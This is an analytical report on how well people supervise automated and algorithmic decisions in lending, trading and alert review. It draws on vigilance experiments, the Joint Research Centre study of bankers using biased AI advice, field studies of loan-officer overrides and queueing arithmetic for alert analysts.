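The slowing that Klein and Feltmate describe is a delay in noticing, not in diagnosis. In the same experiment, an interruption after 40 minutes made people faster again, and a longer interruption helped more. This suggests that at least some of the slowing comes from watching without a break and can be reversed.

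In a fatal crash in the United States in 2018, a self-driving car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before it hit a pedestrian, according to Walter's article in The Parliament Magazine. The car had been in autonomous mode for just under 20 minutes. The average simple reaction time is 0.231 seconds, so even an attentive operator relying on the alert would have reacted too late, though such an operator might have seen the pedestrian without it.

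### Which remedies improve detection

Mackworth found that urging volunteers to be especially attentive had no effect, but a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. In another experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes took up about a tenth of the watch and greatly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. A loan reviewer can pause between files, but a trading desk would need someone else to watch the screen during breaks.

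Adding known targets to a task is a promising way to help people detect rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a T among Ls in sets of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. One set included 50 extra displays with feedback. Some students saw these in a single block, half of them with targets, while others saw them scattered through the task, all with targets. Both versions improved detection of the ordinary targets without increasing false alarms. Students took 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76 to decide that a display had no target, and the feedback screens alone added two and a half minutes per set.

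In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the added displays. The researchers concluded that the added targets helped by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback. A broker who plants orders with three extra zeros may therefore make traders better at spotting extra zeros, but not a program stuck in a loop.

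Feedback after every decision can make rare targets harder to catch. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, people needed more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, and this shift was larger in experiments that gave such feedback. Almost every message confirms that a display had no target, which may teach people not to expect one. A loan reviewer who is told "correct, no problem" after each of 500 sound loans could likewise stop expecting problems.

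Yet feedback helped people judge flawed advice in an online experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), which Walter summarises. Participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations from an algorithm. A simple explanation of the algorithm helped more of them notice that it was biased, but their decisions did not improve on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both their decisions and their ability to spot the bias. Walter expects feedback to work best where the task, the algorithm and the person stay the same.

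In The Parliament Magazine, he gives a gloomier account of an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. He does not mention feedback there. The two accounts are compatible if these people never found out how their earlier decisions had turned out. Lenders often lack this feedback, especially on applicants they declined.

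*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. On that evidence, "declined because reported debts exceed $40,000" should help a reviewer who has the debt records open, since she can check the figure in seconds, whereas "declined because of overall risk profile" gives her nothing to check.

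The same summary includes evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before seeing it. Deciding first takes longer because the person has to do the full job each time. If an underwriter needs 20 minutes to judge a file from scratch and 5 minutes to check a recommendation, deciding first adds at least 15 minutes per file. A lender could do this for a sample of large loans, but a supervisor watching a program lose $10 million a minute would not have time.

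Experiments on accountability and pay give mixed results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other things. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which video-recording people as they searched improved detection overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets. Beck and colleagues offered half their workers a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The offer did not improve accuracy, though the bonus was small and most workers had little chance of winning it.

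Practice can improve sensitivity. A participant at a 1961 symposium on vigilance reported that people who repeated a watch on another day caught more targets and raised fewer false alarms. But Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, in how much the rarity of targets shifted their criterion. Training may therefore teach an underwriter to recognize a forged payslip but leave her reluctant to flag one when forgeries are rare.

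Ranking alerts should help people find the most suspicious cases, but someone still has to decide what to do about them. Taylor and colleagues, whose work Becker and colleagues discuss, asked participants to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. This eliminated the extra misses for rare targets, but it also meant that participants picked an item even when there was no target. When Gillies and Kosovicheva then asked participants whether the item they had picked was the target, the extra misses came back. By analogy, a ranked queue could put a problem loan file at the top, and an underwriter who has seen 50 sound files that morning could still approve it. Neither experiment grouped alerts with a common cause, so neither tests whether people would use the time that grouping could save.

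### A market of people and robots

Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) introduced automation into an experimental market in *Humans in charge of trading robots*. Their 137 participants, students in Melbourne, traded in 17 sessions of eight or nine people. Each session had 15 periods and a single stock. The stock paid a random dividend averaging 50 cents after each period and was worthless after the last, so participants could calculate that it was worth $7.50 at the start and 50 cents less each period.

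In four sessions, the students could trade only by hand. In the other 13, they could also launch simple robots that bought or sold at prices their owners had set. Students in seven of these sessions could stop their robots at any time. In three, a robot ran until the end of the period once launched. In the last three, the same rule applied, and students also paid a penalty if they did not launch a robot soon enough.

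The paper's abstract reports more frequent flash crashes and price surges in early trading when robots were present. The researchers counted a flash event whenever a price change was more than two standard deviations from the average change. They acknowledge, however, that only the sessions with compulsory robots had significantly more flash events than the manual ones. The experiment had three sessions of each locked type, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

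Letting students stop their robots did not clearly make trading safer. In the first period of one session where students could stop their robots freely, they launched 35 robots, although only five were active at any moment. Asparouhova and colleagues attribute that period's large price swings to students constantly replacing their robots.

The odds that a trade was part of a flash crash were about 65% lower if it involved a manual order. Manual orders had no such link to price surges overall, and small manual orders that triggered a trade were associated with more surges. People chose when to trade by hand, so these patterns do not prove that manual orders prevented crashes. The experiment studied people trading alongside automation, and nobody had the job of catching a malfunctioning robot, so it is only indirect evidence about supervision.

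### How far the results carry over to finance

Most of these experiments used students or online workers, and finance professionals may judge individual cases better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine found bias under similar conditions, but their evidence was much weaker. These are small numbers, but they suggest that an experienced underwriter would catch more than 31% of rule errors in loan files.

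Participants in the experiments had only the display in front of them, but a professional can also check other sources. An underwriter can phone an employer, and a trader can ask a colleague whether the client really meant to sell $400 million of shares.

Higher stakes should make people try harder, but the experiments give little reason to expect that effort alone would improve monitoring much. Higher stakes can also make people want more evidence before they intervene, because shutting down a sound trading program loses business, whereas a false alarm in a letter search has no consequences for the participant.

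Real errors are rare, which is likely to make reviewers perform worse. More than half of the scored figures in the experiment by Beck and colleagues were wrong, so participants had good reason to keep looking. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2 to 5% of displays, and the shift grew as targets became rarer. Few experiments went below 1%, so any estimate of how much worse people become at one in 10,000 is largely a guess. However, experiments that give feedback after every search probably exaggerate the effect for jobs in which reviewers seldom learn whether they were right.

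Participants in a search task also know exactly what they are looking for. A loan reviewer with a checklist of common faults is in a similar position. A trading supervisor waits hours or months between incidents, and the next failure may be one that has never happened before, so the expert's advantage probably helps least in that job.

Firms can partly measure how well their own supervisors catch faults. Many countries require airports to project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, partly to monitor how well each screener performs. A lender could plant faulty applications among real ones and count how many its underwriters stop, as long as it removed the fakes before payout. The score would apply only to the kinds of fault it planted.

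## Experiments in which people review automated loan recommendations

The monitoring experiments mostly used students and online workers, but the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran a test with professionals from retail banking and human resources. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 of these professionals in Italy and Germany, half from each field, to choose whom to lend to or whom to hire. Some decided alone, and others had advice from one of two AI systems, one of which took gender and nationality into account. The professionals followed both systems about equally often, and neither system improved their choices.

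Ben Green and Yiling Chen tried to define good use of algorithmic advice in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) lists their three principles: people should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it; they should judge its performance and their own correctly, and rely on it accordingly; and they should use it without bias by race, gender or similar attributes. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation from a good model could meet the first principle but fail the second, because she would accept the recommendations just as readily if they became inaccurate.

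### How the experiment worked

The researchers wanted real borrowers, so they began with 528 members of the public. They told each one that a banker might lend them 100 points, worth €4.30, and that the loan would grow to 300 points. Each borrower then chose how much of the 300 points to return, and the average was 108. For the hiring half of the study, the same people spent five minutes adding up small numbers.

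The researchers used these results to train the AI systems. The lending models predicted whether someone would be among the 30% who returned the most. The "discriminatory" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" one left out gender and nationality. The discriminatory model classified 91.7% of borrowers correctly and the fair one 84.5%, compared with 70% for a model that always predicted "no". The researchers warn that these figures may be too high because they did not test the models on new applicants.

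Then 705 bank staff each picked one borrower from each of 12 pairs of applicants. Of the staff, 225 had no advice, 239 had advice from the fair system and 241 had advice from the discriminatory one. The systems gave every applicant an overall grade, from two minuses to two pluses, and a separate grade for each characteristic. A banker with the discriminatory system could see a plus beside "male" and a minus beside "female". Each banker received the amount returned by one of the borrowers they had picked.

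These bankers met several of the conditions for a meaningful interception. About 78% had at least three years' experience in banking. The researchers told those with the discriminatory system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and asked questions to check that they understood how it worked. All the bankers were free to ignore the grades, and none had to decide within seconds. The experiment therefore mainly tested their judgement.

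### How often people followed the advice

Early accounts of the study seem to contradict each other. The team behind it wrote on a news page, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", but reported in a conference abstract, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, that overseers followed the advice in 55% of cases.

The full results largely reconcile the two. People chose the recommended applicant 55% of the time when the recommendation was strongest, with that applicant's overall grade two levels above the other's. Someone who never looked at the grades would still pick the recommended applicant about half the time, because there were only two to choose from. People would reach 55% if they followed the advice in one case out of ten and tossed a coin in the other nine. "Largely ignored" is therefore the better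 description, although the advice had some effect. When the researchers held the applicants' characteristics constant, a better grade still made an applicant more likely to be chosen.

The 55% figure covers both bankers and human-resources staff. Bankers reported relying on the AI somewhat less, rating their reliance at about 2.5 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.8 or 2.9 in human resources. But across the study, people who said they had relied on the system were no more likely to have followed it. A lender that asks its underwriters how much they rely on the credit score may therefore learn little about how often they follow it.

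In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, rather than automation bias. Indifference could produce a similar result. Following the discriminatory lending system would have earned a banker only about 10 extra points, or 43 cents, so participants had little financial reason to study the grades. They were not choosing at random, however, since they tended to favour applicants with higher incomes and better interviews.

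### Telling good advice from bad

The table compares the applicants people chose with those they would have chosen by always following the advice. The lending figures are points returned, and the hiring figures are sums solved correctly.

| Task | Advice | Average result of applicants chosen | Average result if they had followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | None | 109.1 | – |
| Lending | Fair system | 107.2 | 114.9 |
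| Lending | Discriminatory system | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Hiring | None | 59.1 | – |
| Hiring | Fair system | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Hiring | Discriminatory system | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Without advice, neither group did significantly better than chance, and advice did not improve their results. The systems had an unusual advantage because they had learned from the same pool of people the professionals were judging. A lender's model would probably outperform its staff by a smaller margin on new applicants.

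A rough calculation suggests that the bankers' overrides were close to random. Borrowers returned 108 points on average, and those the discriminatory system recommended returned about 120. If the pairs were typical of the whole pool, those it did not recommend returned about 96. A banker who picked the recommended borrower 55% of the time, with no idea which recommendations were mistaken, would then expect about 109 points, close to the 110 that the bankers got.

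Failing to tell good advice from bad is a different problem from following advice too often, and it needs a different remedy. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and a reviewer accepts 95% of each kind. She accepts 19 wrong recommendations and reverses four correct ones, so 23 decisions are wrong. If her manager then tells her to be more sceptical and she accepts only 55% of each kind, she accepts 11 wrong recommendations but reverses 36 correct ones, so 47 decisions are wrong. In signal detection terms, her criterion has changed but her sensitivity is still zero. She needs better information or better training, because a warning about automation bias would only make her override more.

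The equal response to the fair and discriminatory systems is weaker evidence of this problem than it seems, because the discriminatory system predicted repayment better. Participants therefore had a financial reason to follow it more often than the fair one, and a reason to follow it less often if they wanted to avoid discrimination. On average, they rated giving everyone a fair chance about as important as choosing good performers, so the two motives may partly have cancelled out.

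The researchers told both groups of bankers how their system treated gender and nationality. Even so, the bankers with the discriminatory system rated it almost exactly as fair as the other group rated the fair system, a difference of 0.03 points on a four-point scale. The bankers also didn't rate the two systems differently for accuracy.

### Why agreement rates can mislead

Lenders can easily count how often their reviewers agree with the model, but a rate near 100% doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a good reviewer will usually agree with a model that is usually right. Suppose a model makes 1,000 loan recommendations, of which 950 are right. Ana and Tom each override 50, so both agree with the model 95% of the time. Ana finds most of the wrong recommendations, while Tom picks files at random and mostly overrides right ones. Eva never overrides anything, so she agrees with the model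 100% of the time and misses all 50 errors.

| Reviewer | Agreement with the model | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Tom | 95% | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 95 |
| Eva | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Ana and Tom agree with the recommendations equally often, but Ana cuts the number of wrong decisions by more than half, while Tom nearly doubles it. Eva catches none of the wrong recommendations, but the lender is still better off with her than with Tom. To find out who can stop a bad decision, the lender has to check how often each reviewer agreed with the 50 wrong recommendations. Ana agreed with 20% of them, Tom with about 95% and Eva with all of them.

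A target for overrides could therefore do harm. If the lender told Tom to override 10% of files and he kept choosing them at random, he would correct about five wrong recommendations and reverse 95 right ones, leaving 140 wrong decisions.

Planted errors are useful because a lender rarely knows which recommendations are wrong. The Joint Research Centre experiment has a similar advantage. Every borrower decided how much to return before any banker made a choice, so the researchers know the outcomes for rejected applicants as well as chosen ones. The published results don't show how often bankers agreed with the recommendation when the recommended borrower returned less than the other one in the pair, but someone could calculate this from the public data and code.

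### Discrimination in lending and hiring

Across the whole study, participants deciding without advice chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. The bankers among them showed no significant preference by gender, nationality or age, though they gave more weight to income than human-resources staff did.

The main results on how advice changed discrimination combine lending and hiring, so they cannot show how much the bankers were affected. With the discriminatory system, which favoured men and Germans, participants chose Italian applicants less often. Gaudeul and colleagues report in their conference paper that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them, but in the detailed results of the full report, that preference shrank overall and reversed among male participants. In both accounts, human review did not prevent the advice from shifting choices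 towards men.

The fair system reduced the gap between men and women, but it did not change German participants' bias against Italians. People can still take nationality into account when the system they are using does not use nationality.

The researchers also tested whether fair advice could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely, an idea from Khan (2023). Suppose a banker prefers men and will lend to a woman only if he expects her to return at least 20 points more than a man. The woman would return 110 points and the man 100. An accurate system shows the banker a gap of 10, so he chooses the man every time. If the banker has to guess, he will sometimes estimate the gap at 20 or more and choose the woman.

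Gaudeul and colleagues found no consistent sign that advice changed how strongly participants' own preferences affected their choices. Participants who had said they preferred women or Italians were more likely to choose them, but this link was about as strong with advice as without it. However, participants used the advice so little that any effect had little chance to appear.

### What participants said afterwards

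The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. One table in the full report lists four of them as bankers, but the labels on the quotations imply that nine were.

Several interviewees put their employer's interests first. A German banker told the researchers, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Others said they would follow their company's instructions even if they might be biased. A banker who thinks a discriminatory grade serves the bank has little reason to override it, however clearly the screen displays the bias. Interviews with thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude was among the 1,411 participants, but it could plausibly explain why disclosing the bias made so little difference.

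Interviewees also believed they were better than the AI at judging how an applicant's characteristics fit together. One banker, for example, considered an applicant's age, education and likely career as a whole. The researchers suspect that their own display encouraged this belief. It used LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model with a simple one near a particular case and gives each characteristic a positive or negative weight. The grades therefore looked like separate marks that the system had added up, although the underlying model could take combinations of characteristics into account.

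In a follow-up workshop, finance staff asked to compare the system's past recommendations with what happened to the loans. They said that seeing the system succeed would make them trust it more. During the experiment, they could not see these outcomes when deciding whether to follow its advice.

### What the experiment leaves out

Each banker made only twelve choices, so the experiment cannot show how reviewers perform after months of reviewing applications. The bankers had no backlog, and the experiment ended before boredom or habit could have much effect. They might have done better with practice and feedback, or worse with 50 applications waiting.

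The volunteers also had no career at stake. A bank underwriter who overrides the model and approves a loan that later defaults may have to explain herself to her manager. If she accepts a bad recommendation, she can say she followed the model. That could make real underwriters override less often than the volunteers did, though a lender that punished discriminatory decisions could make them override more often.

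Repayment in the experiment depended on generosity, because every borrower would have 300 points to repay from and could keep them all without penalty. Real borrowers owe a fixed amount, and many who default have lost a job or fallen ill. Bankers' experience of judging whether people can afford a loan may therefore have been of little use in predicting how much a stranger would choose to give back.

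The bankers had to lend to someone in every pair, even if they would have declined both applicants. The experiment also had no planted faults, such as a forged document or a misread income, so it does not measure how often bankers would catch one.

The most important difference is probably that the researchers deliberately limited the bankers and the system to the same six characteristics, with gender and nationality hidden from the fair system. This made their decisions easier to compare, but it removed the best reason for overriding a model, which is having information the model lacks. One interviewee said that staff at her bank could depart from the system's risk estimate if they had spoken to the customer and could justify their view.

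## Field studies of loan overrides and alert review

Loan officers often learn facts about a borrower that a credit model's data lacks, such as why her income dipped last spring. Field studies at lenders suggest that reviewers can use such knowledge to improve on a model's recommendations, which the bankers in the Joint Research Centre experiment failed to do. The gains are modest and come from a minority of borrowers.

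### Correcting a few of the model's mistakes

Tian Lu, Hongchang Wang and Yingjie Zhang ran a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. Each evaluator first decided alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision, according to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of his research. In *The Power of Disagreement*, the researchers report that the joint decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. They counted correct refusals as well as correct approvals.

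They also gave some evaluators limited information about the applicant and others rich information, and showed the algorithm's reasons to only some evaluators in each group.

In the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted. Lu gives no figures for these effects in the interview.

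Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm were most likely to be right when its reasons contradicted one another. For example, if the algorithm recommends declining a shopkeeper's application and lists her steady sales and clean repayment record among its main reasons, an evaluator can see that these facts favor approval and look for the error. Evaluators also disagreed more when their general approach to judging applications differed from the algorithm's, but those differences did not improve the final decisions.

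Decisions got worse when loan officers disagreed with the model too often. On a yes-or-no decision, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right, and avoiding a financial loss can require a much higher share. If a repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $3,000, an officer who approves applicants the model would decline must be right six times out of seven to break even. An officer who declines applicants the model would approve breaks even if only one in seven would have defaulted.

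According to Lu, the algorithm's stated reasons made overrides more selective but not much more common. In his research summary, he reports that showing the reasons helped evaluators who had a lot of information about the applicant, but reduced the benefit of working with the algorithm when they had little. This would fit the laboratory finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when people can easily check the answer.

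Lu and Zhang found a similar pattern in *1 + 1 > 2?*, an experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators who had only a large volume of information, or only the algorithm's explanations, could not improve on the algorithm's decisions. Those who had both achieved a significantly lower default rate than the algorithm alone. Lu and Zhang think the combination prompted evaluators to reconsider cases and notice connections they had overlooked.

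Lu and other colleagues have also tried prompting evaluators to think harder, in two microlending experiments still under review. In one experiment, evaluators decided more accurately when the researchers encouraged them to consider the applicant's perspective and circumstances. In the other, evaluators who were told they were the primary authority processed information more deeply and felt more responsible, but Lu claims only that their decisions got no worse. Giving evaluators clear authority may therefore increase effort without improving judgement.

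Human judgement can also introduce bias. In another study, Lu and colleagues estimated that microloan evaluators favoured women, partly from preference and partly from beliefs about who would repay. In their simulations, removing either source of bias made lending fairer and raised the platform's profits.

### Letting lenders adjust a credit limit

Suppliers often let business customers pay weeks after delivery, which makes the suppliers lenders. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers with close to 500,000 borrowers in total. The suppliers used Credit2B, a credit-scoring service whose neural network estimates how likely each customer is to pay on time and recommends a credit limit. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

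On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit and told them to use it to reflect their expertise and private information. Neither group knew about the experiment. Suppliers without the slider could still depart somewhat from the recommendation, depending on their firm's rules, so the experiment compares more discretion with less.

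Suppliers who had the slider deviated further from the recommended limits than the others did, by about 18% of the limit. They made a few large increases and a larger number of small cuts, and did not lend more overall.

Over the next two months, customers' payment defaults fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the rest. This was a mild measure of default, which counted any payment that had become up to 30 days late. But the chance that a supplier would send a debt to a collection agency, a more serious sign of trouble, also fell more among those with the slider.

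Almost all the benefit came from private companies without a Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. For publicly traded companies, and for private ones with social media accounts, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. The model has little information about a private company with no online presence, but a supplier who delivers to it every week may know it well. One customer, for example, had assured its supplier that it would pay eventually because the supplier had allowed it 45 days from the start. Suppliers were more likely to have kept notes like this on the customers for whom their lending decisions departed furthest from the model.

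Extra discretion made repayment worse among customers who borrowed from many suppliers. The suppliers may have accepted this risk to win business, since orders grew 68% more for suppliers with the slider. The order figures are totals for each supplier, so they don't show whether the riskier customers placed the extra orders. If those customers did, an audit based only on repayment would count a deliberate commercial choice as an error of judgement.

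The random assignment makes this the clearest evidence that discretion can improve lending, but the test lasted only two months. Costello and colleagues didn't register in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare, which increases the risk of a chance finding. As a check, they used a machine-learning method to find the borrowers whose credit changed most in response to the slider. It selected a similar group, private companies with at most one social media account and at least four suppliers.

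### Overrides in a lender's records

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of a small-business lender based in Zhejiang, China. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI model decided every loan application. The lender then brought loan officers back, after regulators capped its interest rates at 24% and competition pushed it towards a wider range of borrowers.

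The model now recommends whether to approve each application and suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. The lender assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer talks online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, then makes the final decision.

The sample covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officer had overridden a recommendation to decline in 61% of them. The records omit everyone who was turned down, and officers rarely rejected applicants the model had approved, so the override rate among all applications must have been lower.

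The lender made an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan. Chen and colleagues estimate that it would have made 12,109 yuan per loan by following the model. However, officers' decisions lowered the estimated profit on about 43% of loans.

The higher average is weak evidence that officers caught the model's mistakes, because it came mainly from larger loans. Officers approved about 27% more credit than the model recommended, at lower interest rates and for longer terms. For loans the model would have declined, the comparison also depends on the researchers' assumption that the lender would have lent the money to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate.

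Too few borrowers defaulted to test whether the overrides predicted repayment. The lender usually recovers at least the principal, partly because it pursues late payers hard. Its collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. An unaffordable loan can therefore be profitable for the lender while seriously harming the borrower, and this study would count the officer's approval as a success.

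The records are more informative about when officers do well or badly. Chen and colleagues measured an officer's contribution as the difference in profit between the officer's decision and the model's, as a percentage of the amount lent. It averaged 0.21%.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
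| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer asked for information the model had already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer had fallen behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.00 |
| Borrower also had loans from other institutions | −1.47 |

The hometown result is among the more convincing because officers could not choose their applicants. The link with family support is harder to interpret because an officer may ask about the family before deciding, or may first decide to approve the loan and then look for reasons to put in the file.

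In July 2024, the lender began to judge officers on the default rate of their loans as well as the number they approved. Family support and business prospects then became better predictors of where officers added value, and hometown ties no longer had a significant effect. But officers did even worse than before when they fell behind their colleagues or when borrowers had other loans. At about the same time, the lender also separated the staff who approved loans from those who solicited applications, so the new evaluation may not account for all these changes.

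Earlier studies of discretion in bank lending have produced conflicting results. Costello and colleagues cite Degryse, Liberti, Mosk and Ongena, who found that loan officers' discretion helped predict defaults beyond what public information could. They also cite Puri, Rocholl and Steffen, who found that loans approved through discretion performed no differently from others.

### Which cases to send to people

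Human underwriters may be weakest on the most complicated cases, which lenders often refer to them. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, reports a randomized experiment comparing human and algorithmic underwriting of car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky or complex ones.

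In that experiment, people did the algorithm's job instead of reviewing its work, so it doesn't show that review is useless. Its results fit the Chinese lender's records, in which officers did worst with borrowers who had several loans. The suppliers with the slider, by contrast, did best with customers the model knew little about.

A lender might therefore do better to send underwriters cases in which the model lacks information than cases that are merely complicated. An underwriter may have little to add to an application from someone with six fully documented loans, even though it looks harder than one from someone who has just moved from abroad and has no credit file. For the newcomer's application, the underwriter could phone a former landlord or employer and learn something the model could not have used.

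### The outcomes that lenders never see

Lenders learn whether a borrower repays only if they approve the loan. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the outcome, or "label," is known only for the applicants the lender selected. Costello and colleagues point out that most lending records therefore don't show which rejected applicants would have repaid.

Suppose a loan officer overrides the model on 20 applications. She approves ten that it would have declined, and eight of those borrowers repay. She also declines ten that it would have approved, and nine of those applicants would have repaid. The lender's records show outcomes only for the ten loans she approved, so her overrides appear to be right 80% of the time. Across all 20 overrides, she was right nine times, or 45%.

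The problem also makes the model hard to improve. If the lender retrains it only on repayment records, those records won't include the nine good borrowers she turned away, so the model may learn little about people like them.

Credit limits partly avoid this difficulty. A supplier who cuts a customer's limit from $10,000 to $6,000 still finds out whether the customer pays the $6,000. Outright refusals were still hard to identify in the slider experiment. As a check, the researchers counted customers who disappeared from the data as refused, although some had probably just stopped ordering. The results changed little.

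The Chinese lender's records have a larger gap because privacy law prevents the firm from keeping information about rejected applicants. Chen and colleagues argue, reasonably, that this doesn't distort their estimate of what officers added, since the model and the officer nearly always agreed on those rejections. But a human safeguard should catch the model's mistaken rejections, and the study cannot show how many the officers missed.

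A lender could find out by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise decline. If it declined 2,000 people a month and lent to 1% of them, it would see the outcomes of 20 loans a month. If half of those loans lost $3,000 each and the other half earned $500 each, the test would cost about $25,000 a month. It could also leave ten people with debts they could not repay, so it would make more sense for small loans near the cut-off than for large loans to people in obvious difficulty.

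### Why these reviewers did better

The reviewers in these field studies had advantages over most participants in laboratory experiments. The Chinese loan officers had about half an hour with each applicant, while the online workers who checked greenhouse-gas figures spent less than a minute on each figure. The officers could also ask questions, so one who noticed a lawsuit could find out that it concerned a disputed invoice and would probably end within two months.

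They also had manageable caseloads. Each officer approved about 790 loans on average in 2024, or roughly three per working day, not counting the applications they turned down. The suppliers had far more customers but could concentrate on the few whose limits they had reason to change.

Feedback may have helped too. Suppliers could see each month which customers had paid, and from July 2024 the Chinese officers' evaluations depended partly on defaults. No one has varied caseload, private information and feedback separately in these settings, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Information is the best-tested advantage, because Lu and his colleagues varied it directly.

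Even these reviewers did worse when they were busy. At the Chinese lender, officers approved the most loans from 10 to 11 a.m. and from 4 to 5 p.m., and their contribution was 0.23 percentage points lower in those hours. That drop is slightly larger than their contribution on an average loan. The researchers attribute it to mental fatigue, although officers might also have rushed to finish before a meal.

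The value of private information may also decline as applicants use language models to write their applications. In another experiment that Lu summarises, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with a language model. When the share was 15 to 30%, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers and defaults did not increase. At 60 to 75%, the applications became too similar to tell apart, and evaluators put in less effort and made worse decisions. A live conversation may be harder to polish with a language model, but the experiment did not test one.

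Reviewers may also work harder if they don't see the model's answer. Lu and colleagues tested this with purchasing staff at a Chinese environmental technology firm. Staff who received AI recommendations put in less effort, and costs eventually rose. Staff worked harder when only their managers saw the recommendations. A lender could copy this by having an underwriter decide first and a manager investigate only the files where that decision differs from the model's.

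### From loan files to alert queues

The loan studies are only indirect evidence about staff who review alerts for fraud, money laundering or market abuse. A loan officer deals with an applicant who wants to talk to her, whereas an analyst who suspects money laundering may have to investigate without letting the customer know. If there are many alerts, the analyst also has much less time for each one. Spending half an hour on each of the 5,095 alerts in the earlier calculation would take about 2,550 hours, compared with 340 hours at four minutes each.

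Fraud analysts can learn from some of their mistakes. If an analyst clears a payment made with a stolen card, the cardholder will often complain, and the firm can trace the payment back to the alert. Money laundering usually has no customer who will complain, so the firm may never find out that an analyst wrongly dismissed an alert, just as a lender may never find out that it wrongly declined an applicant.

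This can make the less effective analyst look better. Suppose Priya and Mark each review 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are genuine. Priya passes 30 to investigators, who confirm 15. Mark passes on 10, and they confirm 8. The firm's records show that investigators confirmed 80% of the alerts Mark passed on and only 50% of Priya's. But Mark missed 12 genuine alerts, while Priya missed 5.

The firm could have someone recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts, but a small sample may not be enough. If a colleague rechecked 100 of the 990 alerts that Mark dismissed, the chance that the sample contained none of the 12 he missed would be more than one in four.

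Delays grow much faster than the number of alerts as reviewers approach their capacity. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer, random arrivals and highly variable review times, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = *s* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *s* is the average time per review and *u* is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. With four-minute reviews, an analyst who is busy 80% of the time keeps alerts waiting 16 minutes on average. If 19% more alerts arrive, she is busy 95% of the time and the average wait is 76 minutes. Suppose her bank holds a suspicious payment for one hour and then releases it unless she objects. At the lower workload, she can usually stop a fraudulent payment in time. At the higher one, the money will often have gone before she opens the alert.

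She could shorten the queue by spending less time on each alert. Cutting the average review from four minutes to three would reduce the wait at the higher workload from 76 minutes to about seven. But if the shorter reviews made her miss more fraud, the bank would have to weigh those mistakes against the payments she now reached in time. The bank could avoid this choice by adding a second analyst, which would raise its wage bill, or by holding payments longer, which would mean more delays for honest customers.

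Trade surveillance often cannot stop the trade that triggered the alert, because the trade has already gone through by the time an analyst reviews it. The analyst can still start an investigation or prevent the trader from doing it again. In these cases, a long queue matters mainly because the trader can continue in the meantime. If he manipulates prices once a day and the alert waits two weeks for review, he can do it ten more times.

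## Trading failures reconstructed from official reports

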